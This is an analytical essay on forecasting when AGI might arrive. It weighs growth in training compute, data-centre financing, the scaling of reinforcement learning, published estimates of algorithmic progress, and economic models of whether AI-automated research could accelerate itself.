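A separate study of AI supercomputers by Epoch AI found that the power and cost of the leading system had doubled every year. If both trends continued, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports slightly faster growth since mid-2024, with the power record doubling every ten months. At that pace, it would reach 9 gigawatts in mid-2029. Even if chips become no more efficient than those in Colossus 2, a 9-gigawatt site could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in nine months, which is close to the 2024 estimate. But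 gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so most of the construction that would determine whether growth continues at this pace to 2030 hasn't begun. Developers may also be able to train one model across several sites, in which case no single grid connection would limit the size of a training run.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would occupy the equivalent of about 21 million H100s for nine months. That is roughly all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025, but if the world's stock keeps tripling each year, it will be about 4 percent of the stock by the end of 2028. Production would become a limit if that growth slowed. Growth in new capacity has fallen from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Other suppliers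 are growing too. The computing power of the Google TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Memory could slow the improvement in computation per dollar. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, now makes up 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that only three companies dominate the supply, and that the investment bank Jefferies believes scarcity has given them unprecedented pricing power. Memory matters most when people use a model, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly as the model generates text, and often spends more time waiting for them than calculating.

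We can estimate how much text a larger training run would need from Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind found that the best amount of text grows with the square root of compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP uses about 340,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla, so it needs about 580 times as much text, or 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text. Developers can train on the same text several times, and Genewein and colleagues think models may get past the shortage by learning from data they generate themselves, in simulations or by acting in the world. But models may learn less per FLOP from such data.

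### Can companies borrow the money?

The five largest hyperscalers have so far paid for most of their construction out of cash flow. But their spending is growing about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow is growing about 23 percent. The Decoder reports an Epoch AI projection that spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, had already fallen to $1.2 billion in the year to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier.

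Lenders have been willing to supply more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of this debt carries 5.75 percent interest. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support carries 8.5 percent, partly because those lenders are also repaid last.

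Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. But the guarantee is weakest when lenders would need it most, because a fall in demand for AI would probably reduce Anthropic's revenue, Broadcom's sales and the resale value of the chips at the same time. The deal's $50 billion is also only about 6 percent of what the hyperscalers spent in 2026, so it is little evidence of whether anyone could raise several trillion dollars a year.

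For now, demand for compute is growing faster than supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that companies can't buy enough compute to serve their customers even with record spending, and that the price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in early 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. High demand helps pay for new data centres, but it also means that every chip reserved for training could be used more profitably for something else.

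### Reinforcement learning and run-time compute

Until about 2024, most training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also use a lot at run time, to let a model reason for longer before it answers.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning and run-time compute both scale less well than pretraining. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. From charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, Ord estimated that raising the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent takes 100 times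 as much run-time compute or 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

He also thinks the early gains from reinforcement learning took unusually little extra compute, because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If it uses 1 percent of a training run's compute, a tenfold increase makes the whole run only 9 percent larger. Once it uses half, the same increase makes the run 5.5 times as large. Run-time compute has a different drawback, which is that a model needing 100 times as much computation per answer also costs 100 times as much per answer. This makes the price condition for AGI harder to meet.

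Progress in capabilities hasn't slowed since the shift. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since o1 appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason as o1 does. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Ord's argument, but we would also expect it while reinforcement learning was still cheap to expand. Higher run-time costs may be temporary. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that better chips and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year, which would offset a hundredfold increase in a little over three years. It is unclear what will happen once reinforcement learning takes up most of a training budget that can no longer grow fivefold a year.

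### What a slowdown would do to progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long those tasks take skilled humans. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon for software tasks at a 50 percent success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

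In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. Efficiency in turn improves through experiments, which use compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Here β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find and λ how much extra experiments help. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Whitfill and colleagues assume that *C* and *E* grow in proportion, so

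growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute,

where γ is the percentage gain in the time horizon from 1 percent more effective compute. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer that γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon.

These growth rates are logarithmic, so if compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, its growth rate would be 57 percent of what it was (ln 2.5/ln 5), and the horizon would double every 12 months instead of every seven. Going from a one-hour horizon to a one-month horizon (167 working hours) would take 7.6 years instead of 4.3. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving at their present rate, each doubling would take 28 months.

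To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared versions of different sizes within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because training methods within each family remain nearly constant as compute changes. A single slope relating compute to the time horizon explained 91 percent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95 percent after they corrected for inefficient training. But the gains levelled off slightly in the largest models, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

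They then applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the model, systems reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent success seven years later than the trend suggests. The second delay is longer because systems reach that milestone later, so more of the progress toward it falls in the slow period.

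The model assumes that only compute limits research on algorithms. If labour is the main limit instead, and AI systems can do much of the research themselves, progress could continue while compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude this possibility. The record since 2024 also fits the model poorly. According to METR's figures from January 2026, the time horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, though later estimates are closer to four. Under the model, such an acceleration requires the logarithmic growth rate of compute to nearly double, from fivefold a year to about 17-fold, and estimates of training compute and laboratory capacity do not suggest that it did. Either something other than compute has sped up progress, or a given increase in compute now lengthens the time horizon more than it used to. A compute slowdown could still cause a delay in both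 cases, but the dates of 2029 and 2033 are probably too late.

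## How quickly do better algorithms lower the requirement?

Growth in training compute doesn't fully explain why AI progress has sped up since 2024, and better algorithms are an obvious possible explanation for the rest. Better algorithms also bring AGI closer by reducing the training compute it requires. Suppose AGI requires a thousand times more training compute than is used today, and the compute used grows fivefold a year. The gap would close in 4.3 years if the requirement stayed fixed, in 2.6 years if algorithms cut it threefold each year, and in 1.8 years if they cut it tenfold. Published estimates of the yearly cut range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold, largely because they measure different things.

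### Holding performance fixed

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a test and a score, then find out how much compute each generation of methods needs to reach that score. Some researchers report the result as a halving time and others as a yearly factor. If the requirement halves every *T* months, it falls in a year by a factor of

2^(12/*T*).

A computing requirement that halves every eight months falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year, and one that halves every two months falls by a factor of 64.

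In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained later designs from open-source code and counted the computation each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and did about half as much computation on each pass. The computation required therefore halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, gave only an elevenfold gain over the same seven years.

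The figure depends on details that have little to do with algorithms. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain.

The choice of target matters even more, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains. An old program can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods seem to add little. But the same program may need practically unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so new methods seem to explain almost all of the progress.

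### Fitting a curve to many models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, avoided choosing a single target by fitting a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from DeepMind's formula for a model's loss and let each parameter (*N*) and training token (*D*) count for more as the years passed:

*N*_eff = *N* × e^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*_eff = *D* × e^(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀)).

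Here *Y* is the year a model came out, *Y*₀ is a base year, and *a* and *b* are fitted rates of improvement. Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so algorithms raise effective compute at the rate *a* + *b*. For example, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight months.

The fit gave a halving time of about eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This means the compute requirement falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Many forecasts now use this result, rounded to threefold. Genewein and colleagues, for example, multiply it by their estimate of roughly fourfold yearly growth in training compute and round the product down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute.

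*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that two other sources give nearly the same rate. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put it at fourfold a year, and a study of open-model prices found threefold after allowing for cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because Amodei was guessing and prices depend on the cost of running a model rather than training it.

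The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at the same time. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the compute-slowdown model, objected that some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. If those laboratories also have more compute, the fit can't reliably separate the two advantages. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, accepts that progress might be up to nine times slower than he had estimated. He also reports that newer data widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

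Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned from predicting text to solving problems. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 179 models, and assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation by the same recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted that gain from compute alone would have to multiply compute by

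e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6,

so algorithms and data together cut the requirement about sixfold a year.

That estimate relies on only twelve Llama models. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold cut a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives about a twentyfold cut. Compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, which leaves more of the industry's progress to be explained by algorithms. Across the three generations, the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

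### Catching up with the leaders

The fastest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI researcher Aaron Scher wanted to know how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after someone first achieves it. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. He then drew a line through those models and measured its slope.

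The median slope was a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gave 57-fold. Some lines are based on very few models, and the slopes range from twofold to 30,000-fold. The steepest line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score band about a week later with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, and it is implausible that algorithms improved tenfold in that week. The line is still very steep without Grok 3, however, and Scher found that removing any other single model rarely lowered the rates to threefold.

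A simpler comparison also suggests fast progress. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model performed better, although it was trained with about a tenth of the compute. But part of the saving in training compute comes from having the newer model reason at length before it answers, which takes more compute per use. Newer models may also do better because their developers trained them for the kinds of questions used in benchmarks.

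After considering these problems, Scher estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score with a twentieth of its compute. A commenter who thought his method unreliable still predicted about a thirteenth of the compute. The deadline has just passed, but a fair check requires scores from the same version of the index, and Scher expected its mix of tests to change.

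Catching up is easier than leading, but the reasons are little help in predicting how soon AGI will arrive. A follower knows that the result is possible and may know how the leader achieved it. It can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 3 percent of the training compute. This 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute that Google had already spent on BERT. A laboratory trying to build the first AGI could not make the same saving, because it would have no finished AGI to imitate.

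### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but they now select text carefully, generate much of it with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data. Millidge also saw signs that new model designs and training methods were starting to contribute more.

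The most direct test so far is Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much.

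Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold, but moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 improved efficiency only about 15-fold in six years, or 1.57-fold a year, so the gains evidently overlap. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering helps small models unusually much, because they have little room for useless text, and that many new designs matter mainly because they stop very large training runs from failing. Most of the datasets they used were selected from the same web archive, so the gains from better filtering will eventually run out.

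In 2026, Ho's best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning, was 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. We calculated the table's last column to show how far the estimates diverge when they compound.

| Estimate | What it compares | Fall in required compute per year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 23-fold |
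| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 500-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on many benchmarks | 6-fold | 47,000-fold |
| Scher | Cheapest model to match an earlier score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 57-fold | 17 million- to 34 billion-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small models with public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 15-fold |
| Epoch AI | Ho's overall judgement, 2026 | 10-fold | 1 million-fold |

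When we compared today's largest training runs with the biological anchors, we assumed that algorithms had become about 700 times as efficient since 2020, or threefold a year. The table contains both much smaller and much larger figures. Ho himself finds a millionfold gain hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

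### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. Most of the modern components reduced the computing power needed by a factor of less than two. Together, all the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, including the change to the Transformer from the LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017. Even allowing generously for improvements they hadn't tested, they could explain only about a 76-fold gain, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

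They found a likely explanation when they trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers. DeepMind's Chinchilla result, which corrected how developers divide compute between parameters and text, multiplies that gain by 3.7, and all other improvements multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 percent of the total.

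A gain of this kind is partly a gain from hardware, as a little algebra shows. Suppose that the part of the loss a model could still remove falls with compute *C* as *C*^(−*p*) under the old design and as *C*^(−*q*) under the new one, where *q* is larger. To match what the old design achieves with *C*, the new one needs an amount proportional to *C*^(*p*/*q*). The saving is therefore proportional to

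*C* / *C*^(*p*/*q*) = *C*^(1 − *p*/*q*),

which grows whenever *C* does, even if nobody invents anything.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a laboratory that trains the same kind of Transformer every year on a budget that grows 4.1-fold annually. The model includes a component that always halves the compute required. The laboratory's efficiency improves 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. Both measurements are correct, but only the second shows that the laboratory has stopped developing better algorithms.

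The distinction matters most if growth in compute slows. The numbers in that example imply that the saving grows as *C*^0.35. If the laboratory's budget stops growing and only better chips add compute, at 1.49-fold a year, its efficiency relative to the LSTM improves by 15 percent a year instead of 63. A forecaster who kept the old rate would expect effective compute to grow 2.4-fold a year (1.49 × 1.63), but it would actually grow 1.7-fold. This slowdown would be in addition to the one in the compute-slowdown model, where algorithms improve more slowly because researchers can run fewer experiments.

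The finding also conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues, who attribute the gains mostly to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, progress in new methods is less regular than the smooth trend suggests, and much of the trend's smoothness comes from steadily growing budgets.

We don't think their experiments settle the matter. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change the result a lot. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have Transformers. The older data don't settle it either, because Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and these fitted about as well as the one they chose. Epoch AI adds that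 AI capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

### What past innovations cost to develop

If algorithms yield most of their benefit at large scale, only the largest laboratories might be able to invent them. Barnett (2025) checked this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* by listing 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computation used in the experiments described in its original publication.

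The original Transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One chip that sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could repeat them in 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of computation, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be tested without a long training run. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 would still have been possible if no researcher could use more computation than it took to train GPT-2 in 2019, or more than eight H100 chips.

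These figures leave out most of the resources needed to find an innovation. Publications rarely describe failed experiments, and an idea that works in a small model may be useless in a large one. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations disappoint in this way. A method that looks mediocre in a small model may also be very valuable in a large one, but researchers won't find out unless they can test it at that scale. Barnett's count also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress.

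The computation used to develop each innovation is rising as well. Among innovations that used a measurable amount, it grew 2.5-fold a year (95 percent interval: 1.9 to 3.4). If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or 25,000 times as much as the Transformer did. However, this trend reflects how much computation researchers choose to use as their budgets grow, and Barnett thinks they would find ways to use less if they had to.

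### A capability that no system has yet

All of these methods need a performance level that some system has already reached. No system has reached AGI, so a forecaster who says that the computing power it requires falls threefold a year is assuming that progress towards it is about as fast as in image recognition or text prediction. Epoch AI makes this assumption explicit in its calculator for the Direct Approach. The calculator starts from the rate for image recognition, 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year, and multiplies it by an adjustable factor because progress towards transformative models may be faster or slower.

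Other fields of computing suggest that the factor could be far from 1. Hernandez and Brown describe software for a large class of planning and scheduling problems that doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, not counting hardware gains. But Ho and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred algorithm families, which found that only 30 to 43 percent had improved faster than hardware on moderate-sized problems, and that many had hardly improved at all. The tasks with good long-run measurements are the ones researchers have worked hardest to improve. If AGI depends on an ability that nobody has learned to test, such as running a project for a year, algorithms may be improving much more slowly at that than at the benchmarks.

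The measured rates could also be too low. They track how much less compute it takes to match an old achievement, and Hernandez and Brown think that new capabilities are probably a larger part of progress than these efficiency gains. If no practical amount of compute would have made an LSTM write working software, then the Transformer's contribution to that ability was far greater than 352-fold. A comparable invention could suddenly bring AGI within reach, after years in which nobody could have foreseen it from the measured trend.

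The catch-up rates do help predict how much computing power other developers would need to match the first AGI. If that system took 10²⁹ FLOP to train, and the requirement then fell 20-fold a year, as Scher estimates, another developer could match it a year later with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about as much as Colossus 2 could perform in 100 days. That developer might well need the first system's outputs, or at least some knowledge of how it was built.

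## Does the remaining research get harder, or does AI make it easier?

Algorithms have improved while laboratories have put far more into research each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, on top of the growth in computing power. If each improvement takes more work than the last, progress will slow when staff and computing power stop growing so quickly. But AI systems now do part of the research, and if each generation can do more of it, progress could continue or even speed up.

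### Ideas become harder to find

In many fields, a given improvement takes more research than it used to. The best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the doublings continued at much the same pace, the industry must have been putting in about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of roughly 7 percent a year.

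Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this finding to argue that self-improving AI won't rapidly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. In drug research, for example, a billion dollars (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty US-approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out whoever makes them. Even a small loss of productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

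He also concedes that the problem may not be severe for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is arguing against a long intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind. Somebody who thinks AGI needs only a few more improvements could accept his whole argument and still expect AGI soon.

### The research production function

Economists usually model the two effects with the equation from the compute-slowdown model, in a more general form. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *R* the total research effort, which combines people, AI systems and experiments. Then

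growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *c* is a constant and, as before, λ reflects how much extra effort helps and β how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth that the same effort produces.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and each doubling of efficiency takes

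2^(β−λ)

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table sets β to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Research effort | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2 times as long as the last | 510 years |
| Rises with *A*, λ = 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 10 years |
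| Rises with *A*, λ = 1 | Equally long | 5 years |
| Rises with *A*, λ = 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 2.9 years |

In the last row, the equation implies infinite efficiency in less than four years. Physical limits would prevent that, but nobody knows how far they are above the efficiency of today's algorithms.

The table also shows that AI can help a great deal when λ/β is below 1. Ten doublings take 10 years with λ at 0.8, compared with five centuries if effort never grows, as in the first row. Laboratories have so far kept effort growing by hiring people and buying chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could become the source of that growth. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while AI's capacity for cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once AI's capacity is comparable to people's, total effort would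 grow much faster than it does now, even without any acceleration from better algorithms.

### How large is λ/β?

As in the slowdown model, when *A* and *R* grow steadily, λ/β is the logarithmic growth rate of *A* divided by that of *R*. For Moore's law, *A* doubles every two years, a rate of 0.35 per year, and *R* grew 18-fold over 43 years, a rate of 0.067 per year, so λ/β is about 5.

Moore's law, the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find, is therefore well above the threshold. If chips had been able to design and manufacture better chips by themselves, progress would have accelerated despite an 18-fold fall in research productivity. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives similar figures of 5 to 7 for computing hardware, though it warns that these include gains that came from manufacturing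 experience and economies of scale rather than research. Thorstad's evidence shows that β is above zero, but his conclusion requires β to be larger than λ, which Moore's law doesn't support.

Estimates for software are lower. Forethought reports central values from Epoch AI of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The measures of research effort are also crude. For image recognition, Epoch AI counted the people who had published on the subject, which ignores any change in their skill or computing power.

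Forethought's best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most of the measured values because they leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. Including either might double the figure, though that is a guess. Cunningham and colleagues instead use a value of 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. If efficiency has really grown tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, the same calculation gives 2.1. So nobody can say with confidence whether the true value is above or below 1.

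### Can AI researchers do without experiments?

A thousand extra AI researchers may achieve little if they all must wait for the same chips to test their ideas. In their slowdown model, Whitfill and colleagues assume an extreme version of this, with experimental compute as the only input. At the other extreme, better reasoning could almost completely replace experiments, because a good researcher can discard a bad idea before testing it or test it on a small model.

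Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They consider what would happen if AI could replace human researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed:

- If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and progress accelerates when λ/β is above 1, as before.
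- If σ is exactly 1, more labour always helps, but less than proportionally. Progress accelerates only if (1 − γ) × λ/β is above 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research.
- If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress then accelerates only if ideas become easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

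In the middle case, compute and labour have equal weight, so γ is one half. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.32 times as long as the last, instead of 0.87 times. Progress would accelerate only if λ/β were above 2.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily. But larger models also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

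These results give opposite answers, and the data are too limited to show which is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, one per company per year, and its staff figures don't separate researchers from people in sales or operations. The most serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu had only one reported ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

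Compute can also limit what a good algorithm achieves once it has been found. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the best algorithms give most of their benefit in very large training runs, AI researchers could discover methods that nobody has enough chips to exploit. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which capability stops rising once algorithms have outpaced training compute. They also point out that algorithms may favour large runs partly because laboratories expected to have more compute every year, and so had little reason to look for methods that work well without it.

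### The work that people still do

Even with plenty of compute, a few tasks that only people can do could limit the speed of research. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the process is only ten times faster. People can shift their effort to the remaining tasks, but the share of tasks left still limits the gain. Forethought notes that once AI does 95 percent of research tasks, human researchers can give the other 5 percent about 20 times as much attention as they do now.

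Progress then depends on how fast the list of tasks that only people can do shrinks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model from October, research consists of many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Technological progress lets a given amount of compute do more of the work that AI can already do, and reduces the share of tasks that need people. Running more copies of the same AI system doesn't remove a human bottleneck, but cutting the human share from 10 to 5 percent raises the maximum speed-up from tenfold to twentyfold. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it shows when AI labour can replace human labour, but not whether research as a whole would take off.

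AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that matter. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts of progress because AI helps most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and a better model design is harder to check. They also think AI could become very good at improving algorithms without improving as much at other work. That would speed up AI research but might not bring AGI much closer.

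### How much AI contributes so far

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people wrote the company's code until 2023, then chatbots supplied short snippets for them to copy, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

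Writing eight times as much code doesn't mean making eight times as much progress, because code is only one part of research, longer programs aren't necessarily better, and when code is easy to produce, people write things they would once have skipped. These figures also all come from a company that sells the product.

Estimates of productivity are closer to the quantity used in the model, but they vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR study found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced open-source developers less productive. That finding makes it unlikely that AI-assisted research caused the acceleration in AI progress that began in 2024.

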